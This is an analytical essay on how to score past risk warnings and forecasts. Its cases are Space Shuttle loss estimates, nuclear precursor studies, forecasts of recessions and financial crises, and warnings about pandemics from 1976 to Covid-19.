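NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

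Benjamin and colleagues show two other early predictions, one by Weatherwax and one by Wiggins. The table gives the chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights under each estimate.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins (upper end of range) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 24% |
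| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 16% |

The observed accident rate is 1 in 68, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Two accidents are enough to reject the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, because that record is about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Two accidents are too few to settle whether the engineers or Weatherwax came closer, since the record is only 1.5 times as likely under one of their estimates as under the other.

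Feynman gathered opinions after Challenger, so hindsight may have raised the engineers' figures. But one estimate came from a count that anyone could have made before the accident. The range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubles the risk. NASA officials rejected this reference class without offering another, replying that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

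Engineers disagreed about how likely the Shuttle's main engines were to fail. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. If the consultant had been right, the chance of that record would have been 26% at a risk of 1 in 100 and 7% at 2 in 100. The consultant's estimate therefore looks somewhat too high, though the record does not rule it out.

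NASA later calculated the risk of the early Shuttle flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied a risk model based on 30 years of experience to the Shuttle as it was at various points in its history. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this gave a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. A newspaper account quoted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* gives odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. On those figures, NASA should have expected to lose a Shuttle on two or three of the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing no more than one was about 25%.

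If the reconstruction is right, even the engineers who said 1 in 100 were too optimistic by a factor of about ten. But the analysts knew what had caused both accidents and gave those causes a high probability. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment made just before Challenger's last flight would have found only a fifth of the risk. Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell substantially only after the accidents. The long run of successes had therefore made people feel safer even though the Shuttle was not much safer.

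### Turning near misses into a probability

Challenger exploded after hot gas leaked through a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a booster joint. Gas had already eroded such seals on earlier flights. This erosion was a precursor, a smaller event on the path to disaster, but officials treated it as evidence of safety. They noted that it had gone only a third as deep as a cut that made a seal fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

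Lewis's committee had urged the NRC to analyse precursors at nuclear plants, and the agency began doing so shortly after Three Mile Island. Analysts take each reported fault as given and use an event tree to work out how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is broken. If the other generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and operators then had a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time, the event had a 1 in 500 chance of ending in core damage. Adding up these chances and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimated accident rate.

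Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, used precursors to estimate how often severe core damage occurred at US reactors from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 closely and identified 169 precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the core-melt rate in WASH-1400, although severe core damage is a somewhat broader category than core melt. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate, so the method still relied heavily on a single accident. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory centre that carried out the study, wrote in a preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high, a range so wide that hardly any later record could have contradicted it.

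If the old central estimate were right, US plants would have had between 8 and 20 cases of severe core damage in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years they have run since 1979. They have had none, and the chance of that is only about 1 in 2,000 even at the low end of the range.

Minarick and Kukielka were estimating past risk, though, and expected later changes to reduce it. In *Board Notification*, NRC official Purple (1982) wrote that modifications the agency had already required should remove about 85% of the risk the two had found. The remaining 15% implies one to three accidents since 1979, with a 5% to 32% chance of none. The absence of accidents is therefore equally compatible with a correct estimate followed by effective repairs and with an estimate that was ten times too high from the start. If the warning prompted some of the repairs, it may look wrong partly because it helped prevent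 accidents.

Near misses, or precursors, are more common than meltdowns. In *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counted 74 at US plants from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, still account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that safety oversight works, but with so much of the risk in two events, a real increase could easily go unnoticed. Precursors involving failed emergency generators have become more frequent recently, with 16 in three years, equalling the programme's record.

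### Which side erred

The people who offered reassurance made the larger errors. The Shuttle managers' figure was about 180 times too low even if the true risk was at the bottom of the 95% interval. An earlier official estimate for reactors was also much too low. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of an accident that defeated both the emergency cooling and the containment at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. That rate implies 0.02 such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity, though neither was exactly the accident those experts had in mind. The error in WASH-1400 was much smaller, perhaps three- to fivefold, and might be partly bad luck.

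Warners also overestimated risk. As a forecast, the 1982 precursor rate was at least two and a half times too high, since a 95% upper limit on the US rate after 1979 is about 1 in 1,500. We can't tell from the count whether it was a hundred times too high, because a record without accidents sets no lower limit on the risk. It therefore takes far longer to detect an overestimate from years without accidents than to detect an underestimate from accidents.

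People also study stated risks most closely for technologies that have failed, which makes the track record of reassurances look worse than it is. Rockets provide a partial check on this bias because they fail often enough to give longer records. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. For several launchers, Benjamin and colleagues divided the total early risk by the part that came from known problems. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, about 3 for the American Atlas, and about 1 for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket.

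That pattern suggests multiplying the calculated risk of a new machine by between 3 and 10, and leaving the figure for a well-tested design roughly as it is. This correction would have brought the WASH-1400 estimate into line with the later count. The Shuttle managers' figure, which was not based on a calculation, would still have been too low at 1 in 10,000 even after multiplying it by ten.

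## Forecasts of financial crises and recessions

Economists publish dated growth forecasts for dozens of countries every month, and recessions are far more common than reactor accidents. A scorer can therefore count how often forecasters failed to warn of a recession and how often they predicted one that didn't happen.

### How many recessions economists forecast

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%. The forecasts were monthly averages of private economists' predictions of output growth. An average below zero counted as a forecast of recession.

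| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 |

In the April before a recession year, economists on average expected growth of about 3%, nearly six percentage points too high. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better. At that stage, it forecast 6 of the 153 recessions and gave 14 false alarms.

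Private economists' early warnings of recessions were informative but too rare. Of the 13 recessions they forecast in April of the year before, 5 (38%) happened, about three times the base rate.

These misses don't prove that economists thought a recession was very unlikely, because a growth forecast is a single best guess. An economist who sees a 30% chance that output will fall 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow 3% should forecast growth of 1.5%. Averaging the forecasts also hides any economists who did predict a recession. But the average April forecast for a coming recession year was very close to the average for all years, so listeners could learn almost nothing from it about which countries were in danger.

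An and colleagues consider whether economists miss recessions because they lack information or because they fear that a false alarm would hurt their reputations. Economists also miss booms, which the researchers take as some evidence that economists lack information, but people who are afraid to stand out would miss booms too. Economists also revised their forecasts in a series of small steps in the same direction, which suggests that they were slow to use information they already had.

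Other counts also suggest that early forecasts of recession are rare. According to figures quoted by Mother Jones, there were 220 cases between 1999 and 2014 in which an economy grew one year and shrank the next, and the IMF forecast none of them the previous April. If both counts are right, the six recessions the IMF forecast a year ahead were probably in economies that were already shrinking. The economist Andrew Brigden went back to 1988 and included very small countries such as Nauru. He found that even in the spring of the year itself, the IMF was forecasting fewer than a quarter of the downturns that happened (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

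### Rajan: a mechanism without a date

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that changes in finance might have made a disaster more likely. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005), argues that investment managers have a reason to take risks because their pay rises a lot with high returns and falls little with poor ones. The easiest risks to hide from investors are those that bring in steady income and very rarely cause a huge loss, such as selling insurance against a company's default. Managers also copy each other, because they are unlikely to be fired for losses that everyone else shares, and this can push asset prices far above what the assets are worth. Low interest rates encourage both kinds of behavior.

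Rajan doubted that banks would steady the system in a crisis as they had in 1998, though many people expected them to, because banks were selling many of their loans but keeping the most volatile part of the risk. If prices fell and nobody knew which banks had the losses, banks could stop lending to each other, and a full financial crisis could follow.

Banks did stop trusting each other in this way in 2007 and 2008. Rajan paid more attention to fund managers than to the large banks where many of the losses occurred, but he described most of the mechanism correctly three years before the worst of the crisis. Donald Kohn, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He countered with the "Greenspan doctrine", named after the Fed's chairman, who trusted private interest and technological change to serve the economy well.

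Rajan gave no deadline, and the only probability he offered was a "greater (albeit still small)" chance of a catastrophic meltdown. His warning therefore earns him credit as an analyst of finance, but it can't be used to score his calibration. He acknowledged that nobody knew the probability, so he recommended only cheap precautions, such as having managers keep some of their own money in the funds they ran.

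### Roubini: several dates and two mechanisms

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, did give dates. In *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?*, Roubini and Setser (2005) saw a "meaningful risk" that the regime would break down before the end of 2006. Under it, foreign central banks, mostly in Asia, were financing the US external deficit by buying dollar debt. Roubini and Setser warned that if these banks became less willing to buy it, the dollar would plunge, US long-term interest rates would jump, and falling share and house prices would weaken the economy.

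Brad Setser graded this forecast himself during the 2008 crisis. In *The end of Bretton Woods 2?*, he concedes that the banks collapsed before foreign lending did, and that interest rates on US government debt fell instead of rising. He still thinks the crisis belonged to the same system, because foreign money had helped finance the mortgage boom. But a government that acted on the forecast would have prepared for a run on the dollar rather than a banking collapse.

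By 2006 Roubini was putting most weight on housing. He predicted that house prices would fall, consumers would spend less, and a recession would follow. That is roughly what happened, though his timing was less accurate. Around the end of August he gave several precise forecasts, which appear in The New York Sun's *Frightening Talk of a Monster Recession*.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Recession starts in November or December 2006 | Started in December 2007 |
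| No growth in the last quarter of 2006 | Grew at a rate of about 3% |
| Output falls 2% in 2007 | Grew about 2% |
| Unemployment rises to as much as 6% by mid-2007 | 4.6% in June 2007 |
| S&P 500 share index falls 15–20% by June 2007 | Rose about 15% |

On 7 September 2006, Roubini told an audience at the IMF that he saw a recession "coming by next year", according to Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*. This version of his forecast came true in the last month it could have, since NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) puts the start of the recession in December 2007. He gave a probability above 70% later that month, according to Salon (2006), and 90% in November, according to Calculated Risk's *Roubini* (2006). His Brier score for the 90% forecast is 0.01 if he meant a recession by the end of 2007, but 0.81 if he meant the recession he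 had told the *Sun* would begin that winter.

Roubini then backed away from his recession forecast. The Centre for Independent Studies' *The many crises of Nouriel Roubini* quotes him in January 2007 calling an outright recession "less likely now". By September 2007, when credit markets were already in trouble, he again expected a US recession, according to a seminar transcript published by the IMF (2007). He was right about that, and early enough to be useful, but he did not expect a global recession, and world output fell in 2009.

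The importance of the one-year error depends on how a listener would have acted on the warning. Someone who bet on a fall in share prices by June 2007 lost money. Someone who sold their shares in August 2006 missed a 15% rise, but by the end of 2008 the index was about 30% below where they had sold. A bank regulator could have used the extra year, because banks need time to raise capital. An error of a year can therefore be harmless, but a wrong mechanism usually leads people to take the wrong precaution.

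Roubini's later forecasts were less successful. In June 2011 he saw a one-in-three chance that several troubles would combine to stunt global growth from 2013 (Goff, 2012, *Nouriel Roubini issues 'perfect storm' warning for stocks*). They did not, but that is very weak evidence against a one-in-three forecast. In September 2022 he told interviewers that a US recession was likely by the end of the year and would be "severe, long, and ugly" (Fortune, 2022), and that share prices could fall 40%. The economy grew throughout 2023, and the S&P 500 gained 24% that year.

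The Centre for Independent Studies describes him with an old joke about economists who predicted nine of the last two recessions. The joke fairly describes a tendency, but nobody can work out a hit rate from this list because journalists prefer to quote his gloomiest forecasts.

### Whitney: one precise success and one precise failure

Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, predicted in late 2007 that mortgage losses would force Citigroup to cut its dividend. The bank did so in 2008. Her forecast was specific, unpopular and correct about the cause and timing, but it concerned a single bank, and the crisis had already begun when she made it.

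On 19 December 2010 she made a much larger claim on the television programme *60 Minutes*. According to CBS News' *State Budgets*, she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults, or more, on the bonds of US cities and counties, worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". She reasoned that states in financial trouble would cut their aid to local governments, some of which would then be unable to pay. Asked about investors who had been told not to worry, she said it would be something to worry about "within the next 12 months".

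The columnist Joe Mysak pointed out that week, in a piece quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2010), that the record for a single year was $8.2 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, Whitney was predicting at least 24 times the record. Mysak guessed $5 billion to $10 billion for the coming year.

The total for municipal defaults in 2011 depends on what counts as a default. The Bond Buyer's *Muni Defaults Up 111% and Down 38%, Depending on Data* (2012) gives $1.06 billion from Standard & Poor's, which counted missed payments, and $25.36 billion from a newsletter that also counted borrowers who drew on their reserves. Mysak's forecast was too high under the narrow definition and too low under the wider one, while Whitney's was wrong under both.

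Her deadline then became unclear. Fortune (2011) described the prediction as covering five years. Mysak (2011), in *Meredith Whitney's muni denial doesn't jibe with what ran on 60 Minutes*, quotes her denying that she ever gave a precise estimate for a specific period. After Detroit and Puerto Rico defaulted, the *Wall Street Journal* suggested in 2018 that people would remember her as right but early. InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney was wrong about munis* (2018) replied that being early is the same as being wrong.

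That reply is too strict as a general rule, as Roubini's housing forecast shows, but it is fair in Whitney's case because the mechanism she predicted did not occur either. Detroit and Puerto Rico had been losing people and money for years, and no wave of defaults spread from the states to their cities. Tax revenue recovered, and states raised taxes and cut spending. Her warning may have encouraged states to do this, but nearly all of them had to balance their budgets anyway.

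The false alarm also hurt anyone who sold because of it. Investors pulled $44 billion out of municipal bond funds between November 2010 and May 2011, although some of them left before the broadcast. Those who stayed earned 10.5% in the year after it, according to *Munis shine as Whitney's bombshell turns out to be a dud* (Goff, 2011). Denrell and Fang's work gives little reason to trust a forecaster on the basis of one correct call, as investors did if they sold because Whitney had been right about Citigroup.

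### A list of people who saw it coming

Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, looked for everyone with a good claim to have foreseen the crisis and found twelve people, including Roubini. Each had made a public prediction that connected a fall in house prices to a wider recession, explained their reasoning, and included some timing. Rajan, who gave no date, is not among them. Bezemer argues that the successful forecasters tended to track debts and flows of money between households, firms and banks, which the standard models used by governments mostly omitted.

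His criteria are better than the usual newspaper test, since they exclude people who only claimed afterwards to have known. But he applied them only to a crisis that had happened, and he excluded nobody for predicting other crises that never came. His timing requirement was also loose. One forecast he quotes in the Levy Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* was for "sometime between now and 2008".

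City A.M.'s *Ignore the cranks* objects that so many people make wild predictions that one is bound to be right. If 1,200 commentators each had a 1% chance of publishing a forecast that met Bezemer's criteria, for reasons unrelated to the real danger, we would expect twelve to make the list. Many of the twelve on Bezemer's list pointed to debt, which is some evidence against pure luck. But the list can't establish that people who follow debt forecast better. Testing that would require checking what happened after debt booms in general, including those that ended without a crisis.

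### How early-warning models work

In a statistical early-warning model, the modeller chooses an indicator, such as credit growth, and a threshold. The model gives a signal whenever the indicator crosses the threshold. The signal counts as a hit if a crisis follows within a set period, called the signal window.

Modellers often compare thresholds by their noise-to-signal ratio. This is the share of quiet periods in which the model gave a signal, divided by the share of pre-crisis periods in which it did. A useless model has a ratio of 1, and lower is better. The ratio is the reciprocal of a signal's likelihood ratio.

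Forecasts can have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still miss most recessions. The private economists' forecasts from April of the previous year signalled a recession in 0.7% of years without one and 3.3% of recession years. Their ratio was therefore 0.21, which looks respectable, but they missed 97% of recessions. A modeller who only minimises the ratio may set the threshold so high that the model almost never warns.

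Models also tend to do worse on new data than on the data used to build them. A well-known recession indicator is the US term spread, the interest rate on long-term government debt minus the rate on short-term debt. Casey and Conroy (2023), in *Estimating Ireland's Probability of a Recession*, found that it was one of the variables that helped to predict Irish recessions. A simple rule predicts that a US recession will start within two years of the spread falling below zero. The rule had worked before every US recession since the 1970s. The spread between ten-year and three-month rates then went negative in late 2022 and stayed there for about two years, while the US economy kept growing. Because there have been so few recessions, this one false alarm noticeably worsens the rule's record.

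### Credit booms and banking crises

The best evidence that financial crises come with some warning is in *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), which covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three years, the probability of a crisis starting within the next three was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

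The red zone, or R-zone, signal has two forms. In the household version, household credit growth is in the top fifth of its historical range and house price growth is in the top third. A summary by ING puts the probability of a crisis after such a boom at 37%. The business version uses business credit and share prices. According to Alpha Architect's *Predictable Financial Crises*, the probability of a crisis rises from 14% within one year of a signal to 45% within three.

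So about 60% of the warnings are false alarms. The share of crises the rule catches depends on how often it gives a signal. Suppose it gives one in a tenth of all country-years, and the risk of a crisis in the rest is 7%. It would then flag 39% of the country-years that lead to a crisis and 7% of those that don't. If it gave a signal in a fifth of country-years, these figures would be 59% and 14%. On either assumption, the rule is far more useful than the economists' growth forecasts, but it would still miss a large share of crises.

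The results probably overstate somewhat how well the rule predicts crises. Many of the crises occurred in 2007 and 2008 and are far from independent, and the researchers defined their zones knowing when the crises had happened. But because they also counted the booms that ended harmlessly, their work is much stronger evidence of a link between debt and crises than a list of successful forecasters would be.

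The scoring also depends on the time allowed between a signal and a crisis. The United States was in the household R-zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis came in 2007. With a three-year window, the signals of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms and those of 2004 to 2006 were hits, although all five came from the same boom.

### Which false-alarm rate a regulator should accept

The break-even rule from the case of L'Aquila applies here too. Suppose a banking crisis costs a country 20% of a year's output. After a signal, the regulator can limit mortgage lending and make banks hold more capital for three years. This costs 1% of a year's output and prevents one in four of the crises that would otherwise happen. The figures are invented, but they give a break-even probability of

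1% / (20% × 0.25) = 20%.

The regulator should therefore accept a rule even if up to 80% of its warnings are false alarms. The R-zone is well within that limit, with about 60% false alarms. Acting on a 40% risk saves 2% of a year's output on average, twice what it costs. Acting all the time would be a mistake, because the 7% risk in normal times is well below the 20% needed to break even.

The answer depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only one crisis in ten, the break-even probability rises to 50%, and the regulator should ignore the R-zone even though the model is just as accurate. A very cheap measure can be worth having even in normal years. For example, if closer inspection of banks costs 0.01% of output and prevents one crisis in a hundred, it breaks even at 5%. This was Rajan's argument for cheap precautions.

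Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should "lean against the wind" of credit booms. But a US regulator who had tightened mortgage lending at the first signal in 2002 would have had to defend the decision to voters for four years while house prices kept rising.

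## Case histories: pandemics and weapons of mass destruction

Pandemics and terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction are much rarer than recessions, so a scorer has to judge warnings about them mostly one at a time. The scorer can limit the influence of hindsight by asking the same questions in every case: what did the warner claim, what probability and deadline did they give, what happened, and what did it cost to act?

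### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. It killed one soldier and made about a dozen others ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. Investigators found no other outbreak in the United States or abroad.

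Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the government's response at the request of a later health secretary. On 10 March, the committee advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but none gave a number at the meeting. Three days later, the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" in a memo. Two days after that, Health Secretary David Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March, President Ford announced a "very real possibility" of an epidemic and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

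No pandemic occurred, so a private forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a log score of −0.02, and one of 20% gets 0.04 and −0.22. The outcome is only 1.2 times as likely under the lower forecast, so it is little evidence that any of these experts misjudged the risk. Mathews's statement, read literally as 100%, gets the worst possible score under both rules. The forecast became more extreme as it passed from the committee to Sencer and then to Mathews.

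Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recalling that the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918. But the second fact listed in Sencer's memo was that the new virus was related to the one implicated in that pandemic.

Whether the programme was a good bet depends on the loss it might have prevented. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) surveyed experts and used a 10% chance of an epidemic, which could cost more than $6 billion. If vaccination had prevented half of that loss, spending $135 million would have broken even at a 4.5% chance of an epidemic, so the programme looks worthwhile at 10% but not at 2%. The study also found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best policy, and that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% accepted. The programme vaccinated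 40 to 45 million people, fewer than a third of adults even if every dose went to an adult. More people would presumably have come forward if the disease had spread.

Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis. According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*, the vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies 400 to 450 cases. A trade press article, *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, mentions 25 reported deaths, whereas the virus itself had killed one person.

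Even if officials had known about this side effect in March, it would not have been a decisive objection. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 107 deaths if all 213 million Americans had been vaccinated. The mild pandemic of 1968–69 killed 34,000 Americans, according to a table by the former US health official Tevi Troy. If the vaccine could have prevented half that many deaths, vaccinating everyone would have prevented more deaths than it caused, on average, at any pandemic probability above 0.6%.

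By December, nine months of close surveillance had found only one more human case that nobody could trace directly to pigs. The probability of a pandemic that winter must have been far lower than in March, but officials had not decided what evidence would make them stop. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had asked in March at what point they would store the vaccine instead of using it, but according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that.

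Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have made the vaccine but waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it. The case for waiting was less obvious in March than it looks now. If there was a 10% chance of a pandemic in which vaccination could save 17,000 people, a delay that lost a tenth of that benefit would, on average, lead to 170 more pandemic deaths and prevent about 96 deaths from the vaccine's side effect. The case for waiting grew stronger with each month that the virus did not appear.

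The World Health Organization (WHO) chose to wait and see in 1976. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this to its member states' limited capacity to make vaccine, so the choice is weak evidence of better judgement. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, class the American programme as a regulatory false positive. That describes the outcome correctly, but the decision to make the vaccine was a reasonable bet. The mistakes were to describe a small risk as a large one and to have no plan for stopping.

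### Bird flu in 2005 and swine flu in 2009

The next major influenza warning concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed dozens of people in Asia but did not spread easily between humans. On 29 September 2005 David Nabarro, the United Nations' new influenza coordinator, said he was nearly certain that a pandemic would break out soon, and estimated that it could kill 5 million to 150 million people (CIDRAP, 2005). The next day a WHO spokesman called preparing for up to 7.4 million deaths "the most reasoned position", but added that "you could pick almost any number" (News On 6, *U.N. health agency*, 2005). The Independent found that scientists' predictions of the death toll ranged from under 2 million to 360 million.

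Past pandemics offer a check on these ranges. Troy's table gives about 1 million deaths for the pandemic of 1889–90, 50 million for 1918–20, up to 2 million for 1957–58 and 1 million for 1968–69. Scaled to the world population of 2005, the three milder pandemics would have killed roughly 2 to 4.5 million people each, and the 1918 pandemic about 180 million. The three milder ones therefore fall below Nabarro's range, and the 1918 pandemic falls above it. The WHO's planning figure was high enough for the milder ones but far too low for a repeat of 1918.

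De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts at a meeting about pandemic influenza. The experts' median estimate was a 15% chance that H5N1 would begin to spread efficiently between humans within three years. It did not, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.02 and a log score of −0.16. Nabarro gave no date for his "nearly certain" warning, but if he meant 95% over the same period, he would score 0.90 and −3.0. As in 1976, the public heard a much stronger claim than most of the experts surveyed would have made.

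Some of those who issued warnings also argued that a pandemic was overdue. In ABC News' *Expert Predicts 'Perfect Setup' for Avian Flu Pandemic*, one expert said there had been ten in 300 years, "and we're due for another one sometime soon". Ten in 300 years is a base rate of about 3.3% a year, or 10% over three years. If pandemics occur independently, a long gap does not raise that rate. The *New York Times* cited a 37-year gap in 2005 as a reason for concern, but at that rate a gap of at least 37 years would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

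In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, although much of it was for vaccine factories and drug stockpiles that could be useful whichever strain caused it.

A pandemic did begin in 2009, but the cause was a new H1N1 virus from pigs. In August that year, President Obama's science advisers described a plausible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The eventual estimate was 12,470, according to Medical Xpress (2013). British officials had planned for up to 65,000 deaths, but the country recorded 457. The worldwide figure of 18,500 in Troy's table covers only deaths confirmed by laboratory tests, while a later study estimated between about 150,000 and 575,000. Nabarro was right that a pandemic would come within a few years, but he expected a different virus, and his minimum death toll was more than eight times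 the top of that range.

A milder outcome doesn't show that a planning figure for a bad case was wrong, because the figure isn't a forecast. Britain spent about £1.2 billion on its response. If a life is worth £1 million and the response could have prevented half of 65,000 deaths, the spending would have broken even if that worst case had about a 4% chance of happening. To judge the decision, a scorer needs to know how likely officials thought the worst case was, but they didn't give the public a probability.

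Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story said that it had dropped the requirement for severe disease from its definition of a pandemic just before a virus appeared that fitted only the new definition. Others suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. In 2011 an international committee chaired by Fineberg, who co-wrote the 1978 study, found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for having no consistent way to describe how severe the pandemic was. The WHO was correct about how widely the virus had spread when it declared a pandemic in June 2009, but many people took the declaration as a claim about how many would die.

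### Covid-19 and the claim that a pandemic will come

In September 2019, about three months before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned in *A World at Risk* of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The WHO and the World Bank had set up the board to assess how ready countries were for health emergencies.

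Others had given similar warnings. In 2007 a group of Hong Kong microbiologists warned that the combination of SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats and the eating of exotic mammals in southern China was a time bomb. Bill Gates told a security conference in 2017 that epidemiologists saw a "reasonable probability" of an outbreak within 10 to 15 years that could kill more than 30 million people in under a year.

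The board described the kind of disease correctly but overstated its size. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The board gets no credit for timing because it gave no probability or deadline, and would have been just as right if the pandemic had come in 2040. The microbiologists named the right family of viruses, which is more impressive, but they gave no date either, and scientists still dispute how the outbreak began. Gates gave a deadline, but Covid-19 did not reach his threshold, so his warning could still come true or prove to be a false alarm.

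A scorer needs the base rate of pandemics to judge how easy it is to be right that one will come. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles 395 epidemics that began between 1600 and 1945. It leaves out later ones because vaccines and drugs had changed how epidemics end. It measures each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world population, then combines the distribution of intensities with the number of new epidemics recorded each year from 2000 to 2019.

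On this estimate, an epidemic at least as intense as Covid-19 should occur about once in 59 years, which is a 1.7% chance each year. The chance of at least one is 16% in ten years, 57% in fifty and 82% in a hundred. Someone who predicts a pandemic without a deadline will almost certainly be right eventually, even if they know nothing about viruses.

The 59-year figure is uncertain because it depends on the death toll used for Covid-19. Marani and colleagues used official deaths, about 2.5 million a year. The WHO's estimate of excess deaths is about three times as high, which would make such an event rarer, roughly once in 130 years on Marani and colleagues' distribution. They also point out that lockdowns and other measures saved many lives, whereas older epidemics mostly spread without such measures. If Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people without them, a comparable epidemic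 should occur once in 209 years, which gives their widely quoted 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in a 100-year lifetime.

The rate also changes over time. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 could be expected once every 91 years at the time and once every 400 years now, because fewer new epidemics have been emerging. If the rate of emergence tripled, as they think possible, the interval would shrink to 127 years.

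A cruder count gives a higher figure. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists wars, famines, epidemics and other events that killed at least 0.1% of the world's people. Three twentieth-century epidemics and Covid-19 meet that threshold, or about one every 30 years. The paper also lists 11 events of all kinds since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event per year. Covid-19 killed far less than 1% of humanity.

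The base rate for a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 is therefore somewhere around 1% to 3% a year, which provides a baseline for judging dated warnings. If someone in 2015 had given such a pandemic a 50% chance within ten years, their Brier score would be 0.25 and their log score −0.69. Someone who used the ten-year base rate of 16% would score 0.71 and −1.83. The first forecaster gave the outcome about three times the probability that the second did, which is some evidence that they knew more, but far from proof.

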